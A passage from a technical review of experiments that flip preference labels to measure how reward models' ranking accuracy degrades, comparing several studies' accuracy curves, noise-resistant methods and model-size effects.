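Even the smallest drop in accuracy is probably real. Wu compared single models trained with and without flips using McNemar's test, which checks whether one model gets significantly more of the same test pairs right than the other. The difference was significant in 64% of comparisons at 10% flips and in all of them at 20% and above. A developer with only the noisy model wouldn't notice the drop, because they would have no model trained without flips to compare it with.

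### How much of the accuracy above chance is lost

Wu's abstract describes pairwise accuracy as "virtually unchanged" by flips. DeBERTa's fall of 4.5 points at a 30% flip rate is small relative to an accuracy in the sixties, but larger relative to its margin over random guessing, which scores 50%. If DeBERTa is exactly at chance with 50% flips, where it has lost 17.4 points, its accuracy without flips must be 67.4%. It would then lose 5% of its above-chance accuracy at a flip rate of 10%, 14% at 20% and 26% at 30%.

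DeBERTa's starting accuracy is slightly uncertain. A model trained on random labels can score a little below 50% on a particular test set because it still learns accidental preferences, such as one for longer answers. If DeBERTa's accuracy at 30% flips is only just above 61%, its starting accuracy was nearer to 65.5%, and it has lost 29% of its above-chance accuracy. Under either estimate, flipping 30% of the labels removes more than a quarter of the above-chance accuracy, although accuracy itself drops by only 4.5 points.

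At 30% flips, DeBERTa retains 93% of its accuracy but only about 74% of its above-chance accuracy, so whether the curve counts as flat up to 30% depends on which measure is used.

Almost three-quarters of the total fall in accuracy happens between 30% and 50% flips. In that range, each additional percentage point of flips lowers accuracy by an average of 0.65 points, over three times the 0.2 points between 20% and 30%.

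### Testing the effective-data formula

According to the information calculation, n nearly balanced pairs with flip rate p carry about as much information as (1 − 2p)²n pairs without flips. If each halving of the data lowers accuracy by the same number of points, the drop in accuracy at each flip rate should be proportional to the number of halvings. Dividing each drop in Wu's results by the number of halvings gives 1.4 points per halving at 10% flips and 1.7 at both 20% and 30%. The best single value for all three is also about 1.7.

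| Flip rate | Equivalent pairs without flips | Doublings lost | Calculated drop (points) | Measured drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102,900 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 57,900 | 1.47 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 25,700 | 2.64 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 6,400 | 4.64 | 7.9 | not measured |

The miss at 10% flips is well within measurement error. Models trained with 10% flips rank about 11% of the test pairs differently from models trained without flips, so the difference in accuracy between one model of each kind has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

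The formula has one constant fitted to three points, and many curves that start shallow and steepen would pass near them. The fit could have been poor, so it supports the formula, but only weakly. A more direct test would be to train DeBERTa on 25,700 unflipped pairs and see whether its accuracy also falls by 4.5 points, but Wu did not vary the size of the training set.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, offers a partial check. Its fitted formula for accuracy on the dataset's helpfulness comparisons includes the term 0.015 log D, where D is the number of pairs. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such formulas, each doubling of D adds 1.0 percentage points. At that rate, flipping 30% of the labels would lower DeBERTa's accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with the 4.5 that Wu measured.

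Model size and existing label errors could account for the gap. Shen and colleagues found that smaller models gain more from each doubling of the data, and DeBERTa is very small, with 86 million parameters. When a quarter of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of them is equivalent to losing three doublings of data for a pair with an obvious answer, rather than 2.64. That would reduce the accuracy loss from 1.7 to 1.5 points per doubling, so model size would have to explain the rest.

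Shen and colleagues trained on subsets of each dataset as well as on flipped labels, so their results allow a stricter test of the formula. PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half its pairs to reach 95% of full accuracy, while datasets such as HH-RLHF needed only 10–25%, depending on the model. According to the formula, flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to keeping 16% of the data. Models should therefore retain about 95% of full accuracy on the datasets that need few pairs, and less on PKU-SafeRLHF.

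UltraFeedback and LMSYS fit the formula well, with 92–95% retained. PKU-SafeRLHF is lower, as expected. HH-RLHF should be near 95%, but its four models retained between 79% and 93%, so flips did more harm there than an equivalent cut in data. Wu's DeBERTa models retained 93% on the same dataset, the same as the best of the four. The formula treats a flipped label only as lost evidence, so it leaves out any damage from memorizing wrong labels. It also assumes that the model can still represent the best ranking after the margins have shrunk. Neither study shows which assumption failed, or whether the training runs were simply erratic.

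### What happens between 30% and 50%

Wu measured nothing between 30% and 50% flips, where accuracy collapses. The formula predicts a drop of about 8 points at 40% flips, which would leave DeBERTa at 59–60% accuracy. It can't be right all the way to 50%, because it predicts that accuracy reaches chance at about 48.6% flips, the equivalent of some 130 unflipped pairs, and then falls below chance.

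The estimate of an 8-point drop at 40% flips depends on the choice of curve. Suppose, as in the earlier plateau example, that a model estimates every pair's margin with the same random error, and that the true margin is 2.8 times that error. Scaled to Wu's starting accuracy, the resulting curve also gives a drop of 4.5 points at 30% flips, but it gives 10 points at 40%. It predicts drops of 0.3 points at 10% and 1.5 at 20%, which fit the earlier measurements less well, so the estimate of 8 points is the better of the two.

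If the curve never becomes shallower between 20% and 50% flips, Wu's measurements imply that accuracy drops by 6.5 to 11 points at 40% flips. Extending the slope between 20% and 30% gives the lower limit, and a straight line between 30% and 50% gives the upper limit.

An experiment on graded labels provides a data point inside the gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, which has about 8,700 training pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators recorded which response was better and by how much. The experiment replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of these labels with a random grade and trained for five epochs. A random grade favours either response equally often, so the equivalent flip rate is half the share replaced, or about 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50%. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

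| Equivalent flip rate | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

At the equivalent of 37.5% flips, the average is 72.2%, and the model keeps 65% of its above-chance accuracy. On Wu's fitted curve, DeBERTa retains 61% at the same rate. These figures are closer than expected, given that the dataset, loss, model and test all differ. Both suggest that accuracy falls steeply between 37.5% and 50% flips, since most of the above-chance accuracy remains at 37.5%.

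The categories behind the average follow very different curves. Chat accuracy falls by only seven points up to a flip rate of 37.5%, then by another 33. Safety accuracy holds until 25% but is down about 15 points by 37.5%, an earlier drop than the one Shen and colleagues report at 40%. Chat Hard accuracy starts lower and declines from the beginning, coming within five points of chance at 37.5%. Shen and colleagues' models were too weak to test this category, and the stronger model shows no plateau on it.

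The Reasoning scores are hard to interpret. The model scored 66.8% with entirely random labels, higher than with half of them random, so something besides the preference labels affects the score. In a companion test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one grade up or down, and the Reasoning score rose from 72.6% to 88.1% when the share of moved labels increased from 75% to 100%. Differences of a few points in the RewardBench average may therefore come from chance variation between runs.

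The effective-data formula doesn't fit these averages with a single constant. Accuracy falls by 4.7 points per halving of effective data at the lowest noise level, 4.3 at the next and 3.0 at 37.5%. At that last level, the training set holds roughly as much information as 540 unaltered pairs, yet the model gets 87% of Chat pairs right. A large pretrained model apparently needs very few comparisons to learn the easy distinctions, and the formula's assumption that every doubling adds the same accuracy fails there.

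Im and Li ran the most detailed sweep of this range, testing their theory at flip rates from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with DPO and two related methods, running each setting ten times. In these methods, a response's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward.

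Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF because of its baseline errors. They instead used two Anthropic collections of short statements about a model's own behaviour, each with a fixed correct answer. One covers willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that can't communicate), and the other covers a desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the two answers in the model's internal features is much larger for the trade statements (18.3) than for the safety statements (5.1).

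The distance strongly affected how accuracy changed with the flip rate. Accuracy on the trade statements held steady up to a higher flip rate and then fell steeply, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost in a straight line. Both reached chance at a flip rate of 50%. Im and Li found the same contrast in simulations when they varied how tightly the data cluster, using flip rates 2.5 percentage points apart and 100 runs per setting. Larger training sets also lengthened the plateau.

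This makes it unlikely that accuracy starts to fall faster at the same flip rate for all reward models. Even the formula fitted to Wu's data steepens gradually, with one more percentage point of flips lowering accuracy by 0.1 points at the start, 0.2 at 25% flips, 0.4 at 37.5% and 1.0 at 45%. Shen and colleagues' "30-40%" fairly describes where accuracy on easy pairs begins to drop visibly, but accuracy on hard pairs drops earlier.

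Baseline error also shifts where the curve bends. With a quarter of HH-RLHF labels already wrong, Wu's flip rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30% produce total error rates of 25, 30, 35 and 40%. Wu assumes a baseline of only 10–15%, which would put total error at 34–36% when 30% of labels are flipped. On either estimate, Wu's curve starts at a total error rate well above that of a clean dataset, and two datasets with the same flip rate can be at quite different distances from 50% total error.

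Other experiments that vary the error rate do little to fill the gap. Nishimori and colleagues flipped labels at rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, but they used a small network that ranks images of handwritten digits. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) covers error rates from 5% to 38%, but its simulated annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so the errors are not uniform flips. In that experiment, Bradley-Terry models did better than models trained with a classification loss when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

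Aouad and colleagues also simulated preferences in which errors are more likely for close pairs, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels were wrong. Reward still grew with the number of comparisons at roughly the rate they had found without errors, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect more comparisons are needed before the errors average out.

The missing measurements for Bradley-Terry reward models on ordinary text would take only 15 more DeBERTa runs with Wu's design, five each at flip rates of 35, 40 and 45%. These runs would replace the estimated 8-point drop with a measured curve.

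## Flip-rate results from papers proposing noise-resistant reward models

To show that a noise-resistant reward model beats an ordinary one, researchers usually flip some training labels, train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the altered data, and report its accuracy as a baseline beside that of the new method. These baselines provide separate evidence about the accuracy curve. They cover datasets and base models that neither Wu nor Shen and colleagues tested, and some were measured with 40% of labels flipped, a rate Wu did not measure.

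In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) conclude that ordinary reward models are "highly vulnerable to corrupted supervision", and Pan and colleagues argue that standard training forces a model to memorize wrong labels. Wu, Shen and colleagues, by contrast, describe accuracy as almost unaffected by flips up to about 30%. The measured accuracy losses differ much less than these descriptions suggest.

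### Four methods and their baselines

*Two Minds Better Than One* proposes training two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Flipped pairs tend to have a high loss, so this excludes many of them. Because neither model selects its own training data, each is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

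Duan and colleagues change the last step, in which the model turns its features into a score. Their score is a weighted sum of 1,024 non-negative factors, and training pushes most of them towards zero. A factor that reflects an accidental pattern, such as response length, should end up with little weight.

Jian and colleagues' method, PaTaRM, replaces the numerical scorer with a language model that writes criteria, evaluates a response against them and then gives it a grade. During training, the model writes several evaluations of each response. An evaluation earns a reward if it grades the preferred response above the rejected response's average grade, or the rejected response below the preferred response's average grade.

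Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical technique for pairing two sets of points so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. They pair each labelled response with the model's prediction for a similar response. The distance is large when the label conflicts with predictions for similar responses, and the method leaves the most distant pairs out of training.

The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary Bradley-Terry baselines. The Llama results come from *Two Minds Better Than One*, the Gemma results from Duan and colleagues, and the Qwen3 result from Jian and colleagues. Skywork is a curated preference dataset, and Unified-Feedback is a large, varied one. "Held-out" pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

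| Base model | Training data | Test pairs | No flips | With flips | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B) | HH-RLHF | Held-out | 68.1% | 66.5% at 20%, 60.0% at 40% | 91%, 55% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% at 20%, 64.4% at 40% | 95%, 87% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | UltraFeedback | Held-out | 72.6% | 67.3% at 20%, 62.6% at 40% | 76%, 56% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% at 20%, 66.5% at 40% | 93%, 76% |
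| Llama 3 (3B) | Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% at 20%, 60.6% at 40% | 57%, 31% |
| Gemma 1 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | Held-out | 68.8% | 66.0% at 25% | 85% |
| Gemma 1 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% at 25% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | Held-out | 74.5% | 71.2% at 25% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench | 75.7% | 67.5% at 25% | 68% |
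| Gemma 1 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | Held-out | 72.1% | 69.5% at 25% | 88% |
| Gemma 1 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | RewardBench | 68.2% | 67.3% at 25% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | Held-out | 76.6% | 74.5% at 25% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | RewardBench | 77.5% | 76.4% at 25% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | Mix of chat, code and mathematics pairs | RewardBench | 86.3% (8B), 89.9% (14B) | About 50% at 50% | None |

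Jian and colleagues plot their baseline's results and describe them in words, saying that its best score declines steadily with 10% and 20% of labels flipped and that it performs at chance level with 50% flipped. The table omits Pan and colleagues' baseline because they measured prediction error instead of ranking accuracy and gave no result without flips.

### How the baselines compare with the dedicated sweeps

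On HH-RLHF, the Llama baseline lost 1.6 points of accuracy with 20% of labels flipped and 8.1 points with 40% flipped. Wu's DeBERTa lost 2.5 points at 20%, and the formula fitted to Wu's results predicts a loss of 7.9 points at 40%. The close match at 40% supports the prediction, although it is partly luck because the models differ.

Duan and colleagues' baselines held up slightly better than Wu's. With 25% of labels flipped, they lost 2.1 to 3.3 points of accuracy on held-out pairs and kept 85–92% of their above-chance accuracy. The formula fitted to DeBERTa gives about 80% at that rate, so ordinary reward models did at least as well in a paper proposing a replacement for them as in a dedicated sweep.

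The two dataset sizes also allow a test that Wu's experiment did not, because they show how much accuracy improves with more unflipped data. Going from 40,000 to 400,000 unflipped pairs raised held-out accuracy by 3.3 points for Gemma 1 and 2.1 for Gemma 2, or about 1.0 and 0.6 points per doubling. According to the information calculation, flipping 25% of labels is equivalent to halving the dataset twice if the pairs are nearly balanced, and 3.2 times if annotators split 90–10. With 400,000 pairs, the predicted loss is therefore 2.0 to 3.2 points for Gemma 1, which lost 2.6, and 1.3 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2, which lost 2.1.

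With 40,000 pairs, Gemma 1 lost 2.8 points, which also fits the prediction, but Gemma 2 lost 3.3, more than predicted. Flipping labels in the smaller dataset leaves the equivalent of 10,000 pairs or fewer, and accuracy may rise faster with data at that size than between 40,000 and 400,000.

The Llama baseline was less tolerant of flipped labels on UltraFeedback, where it lost 5.3 points on held-out pairs at 20% flips, retaining 93% of its accuracy. Shen and colleagues' models retained 93–95% of theirs at 30% flips. The difference is real but too small to call one fragile and the other robust.

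### Why the Skywork baseline fell so far

Skywork is the best evidence for calling ordinary reward models fragile. With 20% of labels flipped, it lost 14.4 points on RewardBench, or 43% of its above-chance accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues' HelpSteer2 model lost only 25% of its above-chance accuracy on the same benchmark at the equivalent of 25% flips.

The mild losses on HH-RLHF may partly reflect how noisy its labels already were, because random flips remove more information from reliable labels than from noisy ones. Making up for a 20% flip rate takes about 45 times as much data if annotators label 99% of pairs correctly, but only about 3.4 times as much if they label 75% correctly, as in HH-RLHF.

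Overlap between the training and test data is another possible explanation. Jian and colleagues mark the RewardBench scores of the public Skywork reward models as possibly contaminated, meaning the models may have seen test material during training. If Skywork contains close copies of RewardBench pairs, flipping labels would train the model on wrong answers to test questions. Accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs would help separate the two explanations, but *Two Minds Better Than One* does not report it.

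### The new methods' gains with and without flips

A method that resists flipped labels should gain more over the baseline as the flip rate rises. The next table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Method | Training data | Test pairs | Gain without flips | Gain with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factors | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs, Gemma 1 | Held-out | 5.4 | 5.8 at 25% |
| Non-negative factors | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs, Gemma 2 | Held-out | 2.7 | 3.4 at 25% |
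| Non-negative factors | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs, Gemma 1 | Held-out | 4.9 | 4.9 at 25% |
| Non-negative factors | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs, Gemma 2 | Held-out | 2.2 | 2.9 at 25% |
| Two models | HH-RLHF | Held-out | 4.3 | 4.0 at 20%, 1.1 at 40% |
| Two models | HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 11.1 | 10.4 at 20%, 9.9 at 40% |
| Two models | UltraFeedback | Held-out | 1.0 | 4.4 at 20%, 1.5 at 40% |
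| Two models | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 2.9 | 3.8 at 20%, 5.6 at 40% |
| Two models | Skywork | RewardBench | 2.3 | 9.4 at 20%, 8.8 at 40% |

Duan and colleagues' method gives a more accurate reward model than the baseline on held-out pairs, but most of that gain appears before they flip any labels. Flipping labels widens the gap by at most 0.7 points, so their method loses almost as much accuracy as the baseline does.

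*Two Minds Better Than One* reports in its abstract a gain of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. That figure is for models trained on HH-RLHF, where the gain without added flips was larger, at 11.1 points. This may be because the method also filters out existing errors in HH-RLHF. The results on Skywork are better evidence that the method resists added flips, because the gain there rose from 2.3 points without them to about 9 with them.

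Tuning may account for some of the gains, because researchers have much more reason to tune a new method carefully than to tune the baseline. Duan and colleagues trained their method with a learning rate of 0.00005 and the baselines with 0.00001. Their method passed 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half epochs. Either a better design or the higher learning rate could explain the faster progress. The two-model method's settings also depend on knowing roughly how many labels are wrong, since it discards 20% of pairs normally and 30% when the flip rate is 40%.

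Tuning the baseline poorly makes a new method look better, but it doesn't necessarily make the baseline's accuracy fall faster as more labels are flipped, because it also lowers accuracy before any are flipped. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, the ordinary model averaged 62.8% with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 57.7% to 62.3% for three older noise-resistant methods. Those methods may also have needed more tuning.

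Chance variation between runs is also larger than some of these gains. Duan and colleagues tested GRM, a 2024 method that regularizes a reward model's hidden states (its internal features) by training it to generate text as well as score it. With 40,000 pairs, flipping 25% of labels lowered GRM's accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.7 points on the two base models. With 400,000 pairs, flips raised its accuracy by 2.1 points on Gemma 1 and lowered it by 3.7 on Gemma 2. Flipped labels are unlikely to have improved the model by two points, so a single difference of this size is weak evidence. The evidence that flips hurt ordinary models is stronger, because their held-out accuracy fell in all four comparisons.

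### Checkpoints, epochs and test sets

Jian and colleagues compare the best score each model reaches during training, rather than the final score, which other researchers may report. They give both scores for a generative model that reads two responses together and writes which is better. The table shows that model's RewardBench accuracy at successive points in training.

| Flip rate | Step 0 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
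|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

With 20% flips, the model learned more slowly but reached the same peak. Stopping at step 64 would have shown a loss of about two points, while stopping at step 160 would have shown a small gain. With 50% flips, the model's best score was the 81.4% it had before this stage of training, so reporting only the peak would hide the complete collapse that followed.

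Jian and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry baseline was fragile, with its peak score falling when labels were flipped. Reporting peak rather than final scores can't explain this, because it ignores any later decline and so, if anything, makes a model trained on flipped labels look better.

PaTaRM's best score was higher with 10–20% flips than without any. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial shortcuts, but the gain may be partly due to chance. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so a score near 86% has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, and taking the best of many checkpoints tends to select ones that scored high by chance. The generative model in the table gained less than 0.1 points at its peak. Showing that flips help would require repeated runs.

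The number of epochs doesn't explain the dispute either. Wu trained for one epoch and Duan and colleagues for two, yet Duan's baselines kept a larger share of their above-chance accuracy. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 600 epochs, but they trained a small network and stopped after 30 epochs without improvement in validation results.

Dataset size matters more, at least on RewardBench. With 25% flips, Duan and colleagues' baselines lost 3.4 and 8.2 points after training on 40,000 pairs, but only 0.9 and 1.1 after training on 400,000. The 8.2-point loss calls for some caution because two-thirds of it comes from the Reasoning category, where Gemma 2 fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. Gemma 1's Reasoning score rose by 6.6 points with flips when it trained on the larger dataset, so this category is as erratic here as in Afsharrad and colleagues' results.

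Flips sometimes reduce accuracy less on harder test sets. At 40% flips, the HH-RLHF baseline lost 8.1 points on held-out pairs but only 2.1 on RewardBench. Flips can also raise a score that starts below chance. Gemma 1, trained on 40,000 pairs, scored 37.3% on Chat Hard, so it usually preferred the worse answer. With 25% flips, its score rose to 43.9% because the flips weakened this misleading preference along with the useful ones.

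### What Pan and colleagues' error measures capture

Pan and colleagues argue against ordinary training using a different kind of test. They converted ratings of single responses into high and low classes, flipped 20% of the training labels, and trained a small network to predict the class. They then measured how far its predictions were from the unflipped test labels of 0 or 1.

Flips increase this error even when they don't change any rankings. If a response certainly belongs in the high class, the best prediction after 20% of labels are flipped is 0.8 instead of 1. That adds 0.2 to the absolute error and 0.04 to the squared error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the baseline's mean absolute error was 0.273 and the proposed method's was 0.074, a gap of 0.199. The gap was about 0.17 on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Nearly all of these gaps could come from flips pulling the baseline's predictions towards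 the middle.

The squared errors suggest that Pan and colleagues' method does more than undo this effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, F-correction, an older method that adjusts the loss for the flip rate, reduced the absolute error to 0.113 but the squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. Pan and colleagues' method reached a squared error of 0.057. It may well rank responses better too, but they don't report ranking accuracy, so their results don't show how much ranking accuracy ordinary training loses.

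Pan and colleagues' baseline also had an advantage because its network received features from an existing reward model, which they kept frozen during training. Those features already reflected preferences learned from other data, and the flipped labels could not change them.

### PaTaRM's recovery at 50% flips

When Jian and colleagues flip 50% of the preference labels, their Bradley-Terry baseline falls to chance accuracy, while PaTaRM's accuracy drops at first and then recovers. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information, so any ability PaTaRM shows must come from before this training stage.

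PaTaRM started from Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.1% on RewardBench with only a prompt, before any reward training. Jian and colleagues then fine-tuned it on example evaluations written by a larger model, keeping only pairs in which the larger model graded the preferred response more than two points higher. After this stage it scored 78.3%. PaTaRM could therefore already rank responses going into the comparison at 50% flips, whereas the Bradley-Terry model, whose scoring layer starts untrained, still had to learn how.

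Jian and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit their method with preserving ranking ability from the fine-tuning stage. They also credit the use of several evaluations per response, which they compare to voting. Averaging evaluations makes the grades less random, but it can't reveal whether a pair's label is wrong, because all the evaluations of that pair share the same label.

The reward rule may explain why accuracy recovers. With random labels, an evaluation that grades response A above response B's average is rewarded half the time, and so is one that grades A below it, so random labels don't train the model towards either direction. But in one version of the rule, that reward is 1.4 for a gap of more than two points, 1.2 for a smaller gap, and zero for a tie, so wide gaps in either direction receive more reward on average. A model that already tends to grade the better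 response higher could increase its reward by widening its existing gaps, which would make its rankings more consistent without teaching it anything new about preferences.

PaTaRM does have an advantage over the other generative model, which started at 81.4% and lost all its useful ability. PaTaRM's training seems to do less damage when the labels are worthless. But a developer with worthless labels could skip this training and keep PaTaRM's starting score of 78.3%. Results at 40% flips, where the labels still carry some information, would be a better test of whether PaTaRM can learn from very noisy data and improve on that score.

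## Whether larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels

Most reward models in flip experiments are small. Wu notes that reward models in production typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, while the larger of the two in Wu's sweep has two billion. If tolerance rises with size, the published accuracy curves overstate how much harm flipped labels do in practice. The two main comparisons disagree, and neither isolates the effect of size. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller models usually retained more accuracy, while in Wu's, the larger model kept more of its reward margin.

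### Four models from 350 million to seven billion parameters

The table gives the retained accuracy that Shen and colleagues report for each model and dataset with 30% of labels flipped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (350 million) | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| TinyLlama (1 billion) | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
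| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion) | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

Tolerance does not rise steadily with size. On every dataset except HH-RLHF, both seven-billion-parameter models retained less accuracy than both smaller ones.

Some of these gaps mean little, because retained accuracy favours models that start with lower accuracy. On LMSYS, OPT retained 94.9% and Llama 2 retained 94.6%. If OPT started at 65% accuracy and Llama 2 at 70%, OPT kept 78% of its above-chance accuracy and Llama 2 kept 81%, which reverses the order. The gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to explain this way. An OPT model that started at 75% would keep 78% of its above-chance accuracy, while a Llama 2 model that started at 100% would keep only 70%.

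The PKU-SafeRLHF results also conflict with the finding that larger models gain less from each doubling of the data. If flips only removed information, the larger models should have losses near the low end of the 6–12% range calculated earlier for this dataset. The two smaller models lost 6% and 7%, but the two larger ones lost 9% and 15%, so the flips seem to have harmed the larger models in some other way too.

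### The Llama 2 outlier on HH-RLHF

How close Llama 2 came to chance on HH-RLHF depends on its starting accuracy, which Shen and colleagues plot without giving its exact value. The earlier estimate of 51.3% assumed a starting accuracy of 65%.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports how often Qwen2.5 models of several sizes agree with human labels on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Agreement rises only from about 63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65% at 1.5 billion and 67% at 7 billion. These figures are a better guess at starting accuracy, so the next table uses them.

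| Base model | Assumed accuracy without flips | Accuracy with 30% flips | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 63% | 55.8% | 45% |
| TinyLlama | 65% | 58.6% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 52.9% | 17% |
| Llama 2 chat | 67% | 62.1% | 71% |

Without the outlier, larger models would keep a larger share of their above-chance accuracy on this dataset. OPT is older and weaker than Qwen2.5, so it probably started below 63% and kept even less than the table shows.

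Two other models trained on HH-RLHF lost much less accuracy than Llama 2, which lost more at a flip rate of 30% than either of them did at 40%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, reached 63.3% accuracy when trained with DPO on unflipped labels. Its accuracy was 58.5% at a flip rate of 30% (92% of the original accuracy) and 57.0% at 40% (90%). The Llama 3 baseline in *Two Minds Better Than One* retained 88% of its accuracy at 40% flips. On the curve fitted to Wu's DeBERTa results, a drop of 14 points would require a flip rate of about 47%.

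The simplest explanation is a failed training run, though this is conjecture. Large models can be sensitive to the learning rate, and flipped labels make the training updates more erratic, so a learning rate that works on the original labels may fail once some are flipped. Llama 2 also had the lowest retained accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, which suggests a recurring problem with this model's training. Retraining with new seeds and a lower learning rate would be an easy way to test this.

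The chat version's good result on HH-RLHF may have a separate cause. Shen and colleagues note that its developers had already tuned it with RLHF on part of that dataset. If the model's features already reflected the original preferences, it would have depended less on the new labels, so flipping some of them would have done less harm. The results across datasets fit this explanation, since the chat model retained 2.6 points more than TinyLlama on HH-RLHF but 1.8 to 3.7 points less on the other three. This explanation is also conjecture, because nobody has compared chat models that differ only in whether they were trained on HH-RLHF.

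Excluding HH-RLHF removes both complications. Mean retained accuracy over the other three datasets is 94.2% for OPT, 95.1% for TinyLlama, 90.9% for Llama 2 and 92.2% for its chat version, so the larger models still show no advantage on this measure.

### Wu's ED50 comparison

ED50 is the flip rate at which the mean reward margin falls to half its value without flips. Wu estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the mean margins from each random seed. ED50 was 16.3% for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.4 and 3.2 points, so chance variation between runs does not explain the gap. Wu suggests that a model's capacity affects its robustness and that even larger models may tolerate more flipped labels if the trend continues.

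Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and these two also differ in other ways. DeBERTa is an encoder, which reads a whole text in both directions, while Gemma is a decoder, which reads from left to right and learned by predicting the next word. They were pretrained on different data, and Wu trained DeBERTa with a learning rate of 0.00002 and Gemma with 0.00001. Any of these differences could change how quickly the margins grow and how large they become.

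ED50 also measures margins, not accuracy. At a flip rate of 16.3%, DeBERTa loses half of its mean margin, but its accuracy falls by only about two points according to the formula fitted to it. Gemma's doubled ED50 therefore does not imply that its accuracy holds up twice as well.

In theory, a model can have a higher ED50 simply because it was less confident without flips. Suppose a model trained without flips gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, which is a margin of 2.20. Half that margin, 1.10, corresponds to a 75% chance. Flips at rate p multiply the lead over 50% by (1 − 2p), so the margin halves when the lead falls from 40 percentage points to 25, at a flip rate of 18.8%. The margin halves at a flip rate of 8.3% for a model that starts at 99%, and at 24.7% for one that starts at 60%.

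If a model gave every pair its best margin, its ED50 could not exceed 25%. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the lead over 50%, and because margins grow faster than the lead, this shrinks the margin by at least half. Gemma's ED50 of 32.6% is above this limit, so its margins depended on something besides the information in the labels. They may still have been growing when Gemma's single pass at the lower learning rate ended.

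Separate studies of HH-RLHF give little evidence that larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 baseline kept 55% of its above-chance accuracy, and Pythia kept 53%. The formula fitted to DeBERTa also gives 55%, although DeBERTa is more than 30 times smaller than either model. Because the training methods differ and DeBERTa's figure is an estimate, this comparison could miss a modest effect of size, but it should reveal a large one.

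### Why size could help or hurt

Larger models may tolerate more flipped labels because of what they learn in pretraining. If a model's features already separate good responses from bad ones, it needs few labels to find the right direction in feature space, so its accuracy should drop little even when flips remove most of the information in the labels. Im and Li found a longer plateau when features were better separated, which provides some support, and they also found that the degree of separation depends on the model.

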